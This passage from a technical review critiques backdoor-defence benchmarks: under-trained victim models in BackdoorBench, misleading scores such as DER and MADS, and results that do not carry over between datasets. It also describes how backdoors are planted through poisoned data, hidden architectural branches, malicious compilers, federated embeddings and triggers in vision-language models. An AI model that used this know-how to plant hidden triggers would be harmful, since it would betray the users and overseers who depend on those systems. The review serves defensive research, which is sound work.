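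| Recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before defence (%) | Change after defence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied | Never falls | 91.50 | +1.84 |
| WaNet, swapped | Falls gradually | 94.18 | −0.78 |
| BadNets, as supplied | Falls gradually | 93.71 | −0.50 |
| BadNets, swapped | Never falls | 91.09 | +2.08 |

The direction of the change followed the schedule in all 44 groups of runs, whichever attack's recipe they used. Xu and colleagues recorded this prediction before running the swapped versions, though in their own records and not in an outside registry. They saw the same reversal with BPP, on CIFAR-100 and with a VGG network. They also produced it in BackdoorBox by cutting WaNet's training from 200 passes to 100.

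The schedule affected the backdoors too. WaNet implanted a working backdoor in all eleven models with the gradual schedule, but in only eight without it. The three defences removed BadNets in all 33 tests when the learning rate fell gradually, but in only 15 of 33 when it didn't. A training setting that seems minor can therefore change both columns of a results table.

A twin is useful even when the poisoned model was trained properly. With BadNets, the poisoned model lost 1.01 points after fine-tuning, and its twin lost only 0.13. After I-BAU, the poisoned model lost 3.85 points and the twin 5.70. So most of the loss from fine-tuning seems to depend on the poisoning, while I-BAU does at least as much harm when there is no backdoor. Anti-backdoor learning ruined 41 of 50 twins, probably because it always unlearns some images, even if almost none are poisoned.

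Subtracting the twin's accuracy loss from the published loss doesn't isolate the loss caused by removing the backdoor, though. The poisoned model and its twin may start from different accuracies, and Xu and colleagues found no way to separate the effect of this gap from the effect of removal. They report both losses without adjusting the published one.

### What the schedule changed in other papers

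Xu and colleagues found 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench and read the 48 that propose a defence against backdoors already in a model. In two of these, a claim about clean accuracy depends on the under-trained victim models.

One is *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, the source of the worked example. It reports an average clean accuracy over eight attacks of 91.70% with its defence, TSBD, and 91.34% without a defence. The advantage disappears if the averages exclude the under-trained victim models. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on never-poisoned WaNet twins, their accuracy rose 1.11 points with the supplied schedule and fell 2.59 points with the gradual one.

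The other defence, CGD, reportedly improves accuracy on WaNet by 3.4%. A matching model that was never poisoned gained 2.43 points of accuracy with the supplied schedule and lost 0.41 points with the gradual one. A third paper's claim may have the same problem, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it directly. None of the 48 papers mentions that the victim models are under-trained.

Two in 48 is a small share, and in both papers the error affects a sentence about accuracy, not the evidence that the defence removes backdoors. Correcting for the starting point can't change how defences rank within one attack, because they all start from the same victim model. The problem does affect comparisons across attacks and claims of improvement over "no defence".

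All of the main experiments use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so it isn't clear how large the effect would be on bigger images. One person classified the 48 papers with no second reader to check the decisions, and Xu and colleagues couldn't obtain another 11. Someone who receives an under-trained model and fine-tunes it does gain accuracy, but that gain isn't a benefit of removing the backdoor.

### How a single score can hide the problem

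The defence effectiveness rating used in the worked example comes from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. It is calculated by subtracting the drop in clean accuracy from the drop in ASR, adding 1 and halving the result, with any negative drop counted as zero.

The rating runs from 0 to 1. It is $(1 - 0 + 1)/2 = 1$ if a defence lowers the ASR from 100% to 0% without reducing accuracy, and $(0 - 1 + 1)/2 = 0$ if accuracy falls from 100% to 0% and the ASR stays the same. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, so a rating slightly above that is poor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, for example, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports 0.63 for its best method that checks inputs as they arrive and 0.59 for the strongest older defence.

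Counting negative drops as zero can hide a gain in accuracy. Suppose a defence lowers the ASR from 95% to 5%, a drop of 0.90. If clean accuracy doesn't change, the rating is

$$\frac{0.90 - 0 + 1}{2} = 0.95.$$

Suppose clean accuracy rises from 91.25% to 93.48%, as it did with fine-tuning against WaNet in the earlier example. The "drop" is −0.0223, which the formula replaces with zero, so the rating is still 0.95. Without the replacement it would be about 0.961. The rating is the same whether a defence left accuracy unchanged or finished the victim model's training, so a reader who sees only the rating has no reason to suspect the training recipe.

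The paper justifies the replacement on the grounds that increases in accuracy or ASR "rarely" occur. Yet FT-SAM, the defence it proposes, raised average accuracy by 0.86 points. Xu and colleagues applied the formula to leaderboard results for five defences. The formula hid a gain in 13 of 15 cases with the under-trained victims and in none of 25 with properly trained ones.

Problems with the numbers used to calculate the rating also affect the rating itself. Fine-tuning scores 96.1% in the worked example, but would score about 91.4% if the ASR included triggered aeroplanes. A weak attack also lowers the highest rating a defence can get. In the experiments by Abad and colleagues, WaNet had an average ASR of 47.87% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, so even a perfect defence against it would get a rating of only about 0.74.

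Papers don't always print the formula correctly. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), the accuracy and ASR terms have changed places and the 1 is inside the second maximum:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ACC}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}} + 1)}{2}.$$

If both symbols stand for drops, a perfect defence would score −1. The paper reports ratings of up to 98.39%, so its calculations probably used the correct formula, but anyone who uses the printed one will get different results.

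## Do results carry over to other datasets and architectures?

To learn whether a defence works beyond the dataset its inventors chose, researchers have to run the same code on other datasets and networks. Two groups have done this on a large scale. Abad and colleagues did so in the experimental half of *SoK*. A year earlier, in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested 16 backdoor-removal methods on a different set of datasets.

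Abad and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16. Their five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, the clean-label attack Narcissus, and AdvDoor, which adds one fixed pattern computed to mislead a network. They used poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with 0% as a control. Their count of 2,798 successful runs excludes timeouts and two of the detectors.

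The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in one place and 15 in others. The correct number is 16, because two of the defences, I-BAU and BAN, share one of the 15 rows in its list. The study used three of them (BAN, Neural Cleanse and Unicorn) only to detect backdoors. The results on accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) cover the other 13.

### Some attacks fail without any defence

The table shows the average ASR on ResNet-18 before any defence.

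| Attack | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet-1K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.91 | 97.41 | 79.66 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 51.24 | 84.67 |
| WaNet | 56.41 | 47.87 | 49.01 |
| AdvDoor | 5.85 | 99.22 | 0.02 |
| Narcissus | 0.07 | 83.96 | 0.72 |

AdvDoor and Narcissus work well on CIFAR-100 but hardly at all on the other two datasets. The pattern is the same for the other three networks. On ImageNet-1K, AdvDoor scores 0.02%, which is no more than the roughly 0.04% that a model with 64% accuracy and no backdoor would score by accident.

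The middling numbers are harder to interpret because they seem to be averages over the poisoning rates. Blended's 51% could mean that it half works at every rate, or that it works at high rates and fails at low ones. Some attacks also damaged the victim model. WaNet lowered VGG-19's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.44% to 51.65%, a drop that anyone who knew what accuracy to expect would notice.

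CIFAR-100 is the only dataset on which all five attacks produced backdoors to remove. For MNIST and ImageNet-1K, Abad and colleagues leave out results for attacks that didn't work and discuss only BadNets, Blended and WaNet. A defence's averages on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K therefore cover different sets of attacks.

### How class size limits clean-label attacks

Because a clean-label attack alters only the target class, its highest possible poisoning rate depends on the number of classes. With $K$ classes of equal size, poisoning a share $\epsilon$ of the whole dataset means poisoning a share

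$$\epsilon_{\text{class}} = \epsilon K$$

of the target class. This can't exceed 1, so the poisoning rate can't exceed $1/K$.

| Dataset | Images per class | Highest possible rate | Share of class needed for 0.05% | Share of class needed for 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 0.5% | 10% | 100% |
| ImageNet-1K | About 1,280 | 0.1% | 50% | Impossible |

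On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues could run Narcissus only at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, and at 1% every training image of the target class carries the trigger. On ImageNet-1K, they couldn't reach even their lowest rate.

Poisoning most of a class also makes an attack easier to notice, because the network sees few normal examples of that class and gets worse at recognising it. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) therefore reports accuracy on the target class separately. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, an attack that stamped an arbitrary trigger on correctly labelled images had to poison about 70% of the class to work.

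The class-size limit probably isn't the main reason Narcissus failed on ImageNet-1K. In the original experiments on ResNet-18, Zeng and colleagues poisoned only 0.05% of the data. The ASR was 97.36% with 25 poisoned bird images in CIFAR-10 and 85.81% with 50 poisoned bullfrog images in Tiny ImageNet. Poisoning a whole class of ImageNet-1K gives twice that poisoning rate and about 25 times as many poisoned images as in the Tiny ImageNet test. Class size also can't explain the failure on MNIST, where the limit is about 10%, as on CIFAR-10.

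A likelier explanation is the way the attack computes its trigger. The attacker trains a stand-in for the victim's network on outside images and fine-tunes it on the target class. The next step is to search for a faint pattern $\delta$ that makes this stand-in $f_{\text{sur}}$ more confident about every image $x$ of the target class $t$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_{x \in D_t} L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x + \delta),\, t\big),$$

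where $D_t$ is the set of target-class images, $L$ is the training loss, and no pixel may change by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. When the attacker later uses the trigger, the pattern is three times as strong.

Abad and colleagues don't describe their stand-in network or say whether they strengthened the trigger. AdvDoor also computes its trigger from a network, whereas BadNets, Blended and WaNet don't. Only the two attacks that need this step failed, so the step itself may have gone wrong. Another possible reason on MNIST is that small changes in brightness rarely mislead networks trained on high-contrast digits.

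An attack without such a step can also fail on a new dataset. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, dirty-label BadNets at a 0.05% poisoning rate had an ASR of 88.12% on CIFAR-10 and 0.39% on Tiny ImageNet. On the face dataset PubFig, where they poisoned three of 12,454 images, BadNets never worked, but Narcissus reached 99.89%. They suggest that Narcissus did well there because faces vary less than general photographs, which makes it easier to find a pattern typical of one person, and because the images are larger.

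### Defences on small and large images

The two best defences on MNIST were PDB and neural attention distillation (NAD). In PDB, the defender plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to focus on the same parts of an image as the copy. Both defences kept accuracy between about 92% and 99%, and the attack success rate (ASR) was roughly 10% to 18%.

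The next table gives averages over attacks and architectures at a poisoning rate of 5%. For comparison, the four networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K without any attack or defence.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ASR (%) | ImageNet-1K accuracy (%) | ImageNet-1K ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 62.2 | 22.0 | No result | No result |
| NAD | 61.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
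| Trap and Replace | 53.3 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| CBD | 46.4 | 13.2 | 30.5 | 58.9 |
| I-BAU | 38.6 | 25.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| BadExpert | 82.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| SCALE-UP | 61.2 | 78.0 | 19.0 | 87.1 |
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0 | 79.6 | 15.5 | 97.7 |
| Metasift | 12.2 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 0.5 |

PDB and NAD still offer the best compromise on CIFAR-100, where they reduced the ASR to 1% or less against simple triggers, with accuracy between 60% and 70%. On ImageNet-1K, NAD ruined every network and PDB didn't finish within the time limit. Most of the other defences either left the backdoor in place or destroyed the model's accuracy.

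Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, but it failed on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, it kept the attack success rate at or below 1.4% at every poisoning rate, with accuracy near 71%. On CIFAR-100, it left the model nearly useless even when there was no attack. Someone who had tested it only on CIFAR-100 would have discarded it.

### Why Metasift may have survived

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) designed Metasift to pick a small clean subset out of a poisoned dataset for other defences to use, not as a complete defence. They had found that these defences break down if a few poisoned images get into their supposedly clean data. With 1,000 clean traffic signs, for example, I-BAU reduced the ASR of BadNets from 97.4% to 12.58%. When eight of the 1,000 were poisoned, it reduced the ASR only to 81.82%.

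Metasift relies on poisoned images being different enough from clean ones that a network trained on clean images has a high loss on them. It gives each image a weight and adjusts the weights to find the split where training on one part gives the highest loss on the other. It repeats this with slightly altered images and combines the results to make the selection more reliable. In the original tests, on four datasets and 12 attack settings, all the selected images were clean.

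To turn this into a defence, Abad and colleagues must have trained or fine-tuned a network on the selected images. They don't describe this step, which matters a lot. A network that starts from random weights learns little from a few images per class, which would fit the 12.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without an attack. The 71% on ImageNet-1K would make sense if the networks there started from weights already trained on clean ImageNet images. Fine-tuning on a small clean subset would then preserve the accuracy, and the networks might never have had a backdoor to remove.

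This is a guess, but the computing time supports it. The successful runs took only about an hour and a half on average, and the longest time limit on ImageNet-1K was 24 hours. Training ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K from scratch takes far longer than that on ordinary university hardware. If Metasift did benefit from a clean starting point, its result is little evidence of whether it can clean a model that learned from poisoned data from the beginning.

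### Was the vision transformer pretrained?

The description of the experiments doesn't mention pretraining, but ViT-B/16's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 is hard to explain without it. That accuracy is 12 points higher than that of DenseNet-121, the best of the convolutional networks.

The attacks also affected the ViT differently. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed between 90.56% and 91.20% under all five attacks, while the same attacks lowered the accuracy of some convolutional networks by 10 or even 20 points. Blended had an average attack success rate of 99.46% on the ViT but at most 51.24% on the other networks. Pretraining would produce roughly this pattern, because a network that already has good general features needs to learn little more than the new labels and the trigger.

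Abad and colleagues conclude that how well a defence works depends strongly on the architecture. One example is Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to part of the network and then replaces that part. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the average ASR to about 7% with DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% with ViT-B/16. They see this as a sign that the method suits convolutional networks. If only the ViT was pretrained, that could be the cause instead.

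Comparing a pretrained ViT with a pretrained ResNet-18, or training both from scratch, would help separate the two explanations. The differences among the three convolutional networks are less suspect. For instance, the three detectors worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures, though this test used only ten poisoned models and didn't include ImageNet-1K.

### A consistency score that rewards ruined models

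To measure how well a defence carries over, Abad and colleagues introduce the mean absolute difference score (MADS). They take one experiment, meaning one combination of settings such as the attack, network and poisoning rate, and run it on each dataset in a set $D$. If defence $d$ leaves an ASR of $\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{(i)}$ on dataset $i$ in experiment $e$, and $\mu_{d,e}$ is the mean over the datasets, then over $E$ experiments

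$$\text{MADS}_d = \frac{1}{E\,|D|} \sum_{e=1}^{E} \sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \left| \text{ASR}_{d,e}^{(i)} - \mu_{d,e} \right|.$$

A low score means that the ASR is similar on every dataset. Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 5% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 40, and the three values differ from it by 35, 15 and 50, so

$$\text{MADS} = \frac{35 + 15 + 50}{3} \approx 33.3.$$

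The score can't exceed 44.4 with three datasets, so this defence is very inconsistent. But the formula leaves out clean accuracy, and it doesn't show whether a consistent ASR is low or high. The table compares the example with four other cases. The last two use the undefended ResNet-18 results given earlier.

| Case | ASR on the three datasets (%) | MADS |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5, 25, 90 | 33.3 |
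| Every model always gives the same wrong label, never the target | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Every model always gives the target label | 100, 100, 100 | 0 |
| No defence against BadNets | 99.91, 97.41, 79.66 | 8.4 |
| No defence against Narcissus | 0.07, 83.96, 0.72 | 37.1 |

A defence that ruins every model in the same way gets a perfect MADS score, and doing nothing against BadNets scores much better than the example. A defence can also score poorly because the attack is inconsistent. The last row's score is poor only because the attack itself failed on two datasets.

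The three defences with scores near zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. Abad and colleagues point out that the first two ruin accuracy on ImageNet-1K and that PDB fails there entirely. PDB's score must therefore come from two datasets, both with small images. Publishing the ASR for each dataset beside the clean accuracy would be safer and would take only a few more columns.

### Default settings and missing runs

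The results on ImageNet-1K suggest that defences developed on small images don't work on large ones, but the experiments directly test only whether the defences' published code works there with its default settings. Abad and colleagues chose the defaults to treat all methods equally, and accept that this probably made several defences look worse than they could be.

Default settings that suit one dataset can be far off for another. For FST, a variant of fine-tuning, Dunnett and colleagues used a weight of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 on GTSRB and 0.001 on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-fold range. Someone who used the CIFAR-10 value on ImageNet-1K might well get a useless model and blame FST rather than the setting.

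There is still a good argument for using default settings, since a real defender can't measure the ASR, as Dunnett and colleagues also stress. But a defender can measure clean accuracy. Nobody would deploy a network whose accuracy had fallen to 0.1%, and most people would try gentler settings first. The ruined ImageNet-1K models are therefore weaker evidence of these methods' limits than cases such as BadExpert, where accuracy stayed high and the backdoor survived.

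Missing runs also distort the averages. PDB, AIBD and compatibility clustering were too slow to finish on ImageNet-1K, which is a drawback but doesn't show whether they would remove a backdoor. BadExpert, which tries to recognise triggered inputs, has an average accuracy of 78.7% on ImageNet-1K without an attack, over nine percentage points higher than the undefended networks. Detecting triggers can't make a network that much better at recognising objects, so the average either leaves out some of the weaker networks or counts only the images that BadExpert accepted.

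The control runs for anti-backdoor learning also look odd. Without an attack, models trained with this method averaged 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the same as with no defence. Xu and colleagues found that the method ruined most of the unpoisoned models they tried, so its unlearning step may not have run in these controls.

Averages over different attacks can also create a false trend. On CIFAR-100, NAD's average ASR fell from 33.2% at a poisoning rate of 1% to 20.5% at 5%, as if more poison made its job easier. But Narcissus can't run at 5% on this dataset, so the higher rate leaves out an attack that was hard to remove. Suppose NAD had no effect on Narcissus, whose ASR averaged 69% before any defence, and did as well against the other four attacks at 1% as at 5%. The average at 1% would then be

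$$\frac{4 \times 20.5 + 69}{5} \approx 30.2,$$

which accounts for most of the difference. With ASR varying as much between repeated runs as it does, chance could explain the rest.

### The study with 122,236 experiments

Dunnett and colleagues built on BackdoorBench and used eight attacks, three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet), four architectures and three poisoning rates:

$$8 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 = 288 \text{ attack scenarios.}$$

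They gave each defence 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and repeated every test ten times with different images. Running all 16 methods on this grid would take 138,240 experiments. They ran 122,236, mainly because they tested Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10, couldn't run I-BAU on MobileNet, and included CLP, a pruning method that uses no data.

Their accuracy measures are relative to the model's accuracy before the defence, because a typical Tiny ImageNet model starts much lower than a CIFAR-10 one. If $\text{ACC}$ is clean accuracy and $\text{RA}$ is robust accuracy, the two measures are

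$$\text{ARR} = \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{before}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{RDR} = \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{before}} - \text{RA}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{before}}}.$$

Both are ideally zero. A five-point loss gives an ARR of 5.3% for a model that starts at 94% and 8.6% for one that starts at 58%.

The oldest methods did surprisingly well. No newer pruning method had better medians than fine-pruning, from 2018. Among fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU clearly removed more backdoors than plain fine-tuning, and they lost more clean accuracy. Both come from the group behind BackdoorBench, whose code and default settings the study used, so the defaults for these two methods may have suited these datasets unusually well. That can't fully explain their results, because NPD comes from the same group and didn't beat fine-pruning.

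The defences generally did worse on harder datasets. For most of the eight leading methods, the share of triggered images classified correctly after the defence fell from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB and again to Tiny ImageNet. The ASR after the defence also rose for four of them (FT-SAM, SAU, NPD and adversarial neuron pruning). This happened even though the defender had a larger share of clean data on Tiny ImageNet, where 100 images per class amount to 20% of the training set, compared with 2% for CIFAR-10.

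The amount of clean data mattered most for fine-tuning methods, which lost much more accuracy when they had only two images per class. Pruning methods were less affected. Results also depended on architecture. For example, adversarial neuron pruning and NPD left a higher attack success rate on MobileNet. SAU's results varied the least.

BackdoorBench's problems also affect some of these comparisons. One of the four architectures is EfficientNet-B3, which barely learned CIFAR-10 under the toolkit's 2022 training recipe. Dunnett and colleagues also found that most defences worked better against attacks whose trigger changes from image to image. Three of the four attacks in that group are WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, the ones for which BackdoorBench never lowers the learning rate, so the finding may partly reflect how the victim models were trained.

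### Where the two studies agree

The studies have no dataset in common, and only three defences: NAD, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse. They can't confirm each other's exact numbers, but they agree on several points:

- A defence's results on one dataset are a poor guide to its results on another, and they usually get worse as the task gets harder.
- Results also vary between architectures, although each study has one network whose training makes the comparison doubtful.
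- BadNets isn't always easy to remove, even though nearly everyone tests against it. Compatibility clustering left it with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100, and Dunnett and colleagues found that most methods gave very uneven results against it.
- I-BAU does badly in both. It was worse than plain fine-tuning on all three measures in the 2024 study.

The two studies disagree about whether the poisoning rate matters. Abad and colleagues report that it strongly affects how well defences work, while Dunnett and colleagues found little effect for most methods, though FT-SAM did worse at low rates. One study tested rates from 0.5% to 20%, and the other only from 1% to 10%. At 0.5% some attacks may hardly work, and that alone would change the attack success rate (ASR) measured after a defence.

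We can't tell from either study why defences have trouble with harder datasets, because Tiny ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in number of classes, image size and victim model accuracy all at once, and ImageNet-1K adds longer running times. Testing the same defences on ten ImageNet classes at full resolution, and then on a hundred, would at least separate the effects of image size and number of classes.

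## Which tasks, architectures and attacks are hardly tested?

Nearly all the results so far concern chatbots, speech models, and classifiers for images or text. Attackers can also target other systems, such as object detectors, image generators and game-playing agents, and researchers know much less about some of these than others. Some questions seem to have no studies at all. Others have plenty, but each study uses its own data and measures. Sometimes a suitable benchmark exists, but few papers use it. The distinction between these gaps matters because another benchmark won't help if researchers ignore the ones they already have.

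### Tests that exist but that few papers use

In *SoK*, Abad and colleagues sorted 160 of the 183 defences they covered by the type of data each works on. Of these, 140 work on a single type, mostly images, and only 20 on several, such as images and text. Fourteen of those 20 work on the model's parameters, compared with fewer than half of the 140. Parameters have much the same form whatever the data, so such defences are probably easier to adapt to new types of data. BackdoorMBTI, which covers images, text and audio, came too late for many of these papers to use.

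Defence papers also largely overlook clean-label attacks, as Abad and colleagues conclude, but not entirely. BackdoorBench has included two such attacks since 2022, and one of them, SIG, is among the five most tested attacks.

Only nine of the 183 papers report how stealthy their attacks are. An attack can be hard to detect in one way and easy to detect in another. People rarely notice the warping in a WaNet image, but the image stands out in the network's internal activations. Images altered by Adap-Blend, an attack designed to evade defences, are easier for people to notice but stand out less in the activations. A defence that inspects activations may therefore catch WaNet and miss Adap-Blend, and a paper that tests only WaNet won't reveal that weakness.

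About 58% of the defences consider an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. The share is about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. The 58% is more believable than the claim in the introduction to *SoK* that such tests almost never happen, because it matches the average of the two shares weighted by number of papers. But it doesn't measure how hard researchers tried to break their own defences, which they have little reason to do.

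A fixed benchmark can't fully test defences against adaptive attacks. It can include attacks that evade older defences, but somebody has to design an adaptive attack for each new defence. The experiments in *SoK* have the same limit because they test every defence against the same five published attacks.

### Backdoors in a network's structure

The image attacks described so far don't change the network's architecture, which the customer specifies in the BadNets scenario. But someone who downloads a finished model usually receives the architecture along with the weights, and an attacker can hide a backdoor in the architecture itself.

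Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, survey these attacks. A simple one adds a hidden branch to the network. If $h(x)$ is the output of the normal early layers, $b(x)$ the output of the branch and $c$ the remaining layers, the altered network computes

$$F(x) = c\big(h(x) + b(x)\big), \qquad b(x) = 0 \text{ unless } x \text{ contains the trigger.}$$

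When the trigger appears, the branch produces values large enough to override the normal ones. It can consist entirely of fixed operations, such as a test for a checkerboard pattern, in which case it has no weights for training to change. It outputs zero on clean images, so clean training data doesn't reveal it.

Langford and colleagues tested this by resetting all the weights of a backdoored network and retraining it on clean ImageNet data. According to the survey, the attack success rate was still 96.2%, compared with less than 2% for a BadNets backdoor. The BadNets result is expected, because resetting the weights erases everything the network had learned. In the same group's user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

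A suite of poisoned datasets can't contain such a backdoor, because it supplies only altered images and a standard network to train on them. In this attack the images may all be clean, and a standard network trained on them would be clean too. A benchmark for this attack has to distribute the altered models or the code that builds them. It should also mark the malicious parts, so that researchers can check whether a defence removed all of them.

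Childress and colleagues looked for structural backdoors in existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Structural backdoors, as of July 2025 |
|---|---|
| TrojAI | Minimal, with no multi-branch or compiler attacks |
| BackdoorBench | A few simple ones in single layers |
| Backdoor-detection contests at NeurIPS, an AI conference | None |
| TrojanZoo | None |
| BackdoorLLM | None |
| Sets made for individual papers | Occasional small examples |

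The table's entry for TrojAI may be a little harsh, since the survey also says that one round of that competition produced the first public set of models containing hidden branches. The entry for BackdoorBench is hard to check because the table doesn't name the attacks.

Structural backdoors have been studied, but there are hardly any shared tests for them because most researchers have made their own test models. Bober-Irizar and colleagues used about 20 variants of AlexNet with a checkerboard trigger, and Pang and colleagues tampered with software that designs networks automatically for CIFAR. The least tested attacks are those through a compiler, the software that converts a trained network for a particular device. A malicious compiler can add the backdoor branch after everyone has inspected the original code.

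It is unclear how often structural backdoors occur outside research. Protect AI, a security company, scanned 4.47 million model versions and raised about 352,000 warnings. The warnings cover many kinds of problem, and only some look like structural backdoors. Childress and colleagues know of no public analysis that has activated one of the suspicious branches.

### Vertical federated learning

In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different kinds of data about the same people, whereas in ordinary federated learning they hold the same kind of data about different people. For example, an insurer might want to predict a customer's risk using data from a hospital and a maker of fitness trackers, neither of which is allowed to share its records.

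Each contributor $i$ therefore runs its own network $B_i$ on its data $x_i$ and sends the insurer only an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the record. The insurer combines the embeddings with a further network $T$:

$$\hat{y} = T\big(B_1(x_1), B_2(x_2), \dots, B_N(x_N)\big).$$

During training, the insurer tells each contributor how to adjust its network but does not share the labels. A malicious contributor can plant a backdoor by sending altered embeddings during training, then activate it by adding the trigger to a customer's embedding.

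*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BVBench, a benchmark with nine attacks and eight defences. Earlier papers used different networks, optimisers and learning rates, and all of them relied on artificial datasets, typically made by cutting CIFAR-10 images into parts and assigning the parts to imaginary organisations. BVBench runs every method with the same configuration and adds five datasets whose features divide naturally between parties.

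The table shows the ASR of four of the attacks, averaged over all target classes.

| Dataset | Parties | Classes | BackSplitVFL (%) | LMP (%) | BAEVFL (%) | VILLAIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 88.04 | 92.04 | 68.11 | 9.99 |
| Satellite | 16 | 4 | 100.00 | 69.35 | 27.52 | 15.10 |
| KUHAR | 2 | 18 | 72.11 | 36.36 | 5.56 | 0.04 |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 5 | 98.84 | 58.30 | 27.85 | 26.34 |
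| Vehicle | 2 | 3 | 87.61 | 96.19 | 33.33 | 40.87 |
| NUSWIDE | 5 | 2 | 82.04 | 99.97 | 69.95 | 55.27 |

Some of these attacks didn't work at all. If a model gives every triggered record the same label, whichever class the attacker wanted, the ASR is 100% for one target and 0% for the others. With $K$ classes, the average is $1/K$, or 33.33% for three classes and 5.56% for 18. These are exactly BAEVFL's results on Vehicle and KUHAR.

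BackSplitVFL reached at least 72% on all six datasets, so Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that no attack performs well everywhere seems too strong. But the insurer can easily tell the attack's altered embeddings from normal ones, and when the attack was used with several targets at once on Satellite, it worked only for the largest class.

The low scores also need some caution, because more than half of the methods had no official code and Zhao and colleagues had to reimplement them. A single configuration may also suit some attacks badly. The original VILLAIN paper, for instance, used a VGG-16 network. The benchmark therefore can't establish that VILLAIN never works, though it does show that published success rates depend heavily on the set-up.

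The most serious problem is that every attack needs some information about the task, such as a few records that belong to the target class, while a real contributor may not even know what the insurer is predicting. Zhao and colleagues found no existing attack that is feasible without such knowledge, so there is no working example of the most realistic version of the threat to test defences on.

The defences did poorly too. GBD reduced the average ASR on Vehicle from 73.68% to 37.61% and hardly lowered clean accuracy. But with GBD, only 32.06% of triggered records received the correct label, fewer than the 35.66% without a defence. VFLIP seems to have broken some models. On NUSWIDE, which has two classes, accuracy under VFLIP was 41.94% both with and without the trigger and ASR was exactly 50%, as could happen if the model gave every record the same label.

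BVBench provides a shared benchmark that this area lacked. It dates from August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether other groups will use it.

### Image generation and image-text models

Image generators have had a benchmark for longer. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Some generate images without instructions, while others, such as Stable Diffusion, follow a text prompt. The attacker can put the trigger in the starting noise or in the prompt.

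BackdoorDM has nine attacks, four defences and five kinds of target: a fixed image, a patch on the image, an added object, a replaced object, and a change of style. A fixed image is easy to check pixel by pixel. For most of the other targets, Lin and colleagues use GPT-4o to judge whether the attack worked and whether the rest of the image still fits the prompt. Two of the defences deal with triggers in prompts or with text-to-image models, and the other two with triggers in noise or with models that take no prompt, so any one attack is tested against only about half of them.

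Models that take both images and text also have a benchmark. In July 2025, Childress and colleagues found no public benchmark for triggers that combine the two. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) appeared four months later, with 12 attacks that put the trigger in the text, the image or both. It uses two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The training data come from COCO (a large set of everyday photographs with captions), VQAv2 (questions about images) and LLaVA-Instruct (conversations about images).

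The next table shows how often the trigger made each model refuse to answer, with about 1% of the training data poisoned.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | Qwen2.5-VL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets in the text | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| BadNets patch on the image | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Blended pattern over the image | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| SIG wave pattern over the image | 0.0 | 14.0 |

The patch that nearly every image study uses hardly works here. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the difference to the models attending more to text than to images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Blended pattern worked well on LLaVA. Perhaps a small patch has too little effect on the features that the image encoder passes to the language model.

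The patch's apparent ASR of 32.3% for harmful requests on LLaVA isn't evidence of a backdoor, because the unattacked model already complied with 35.6% of such requests.

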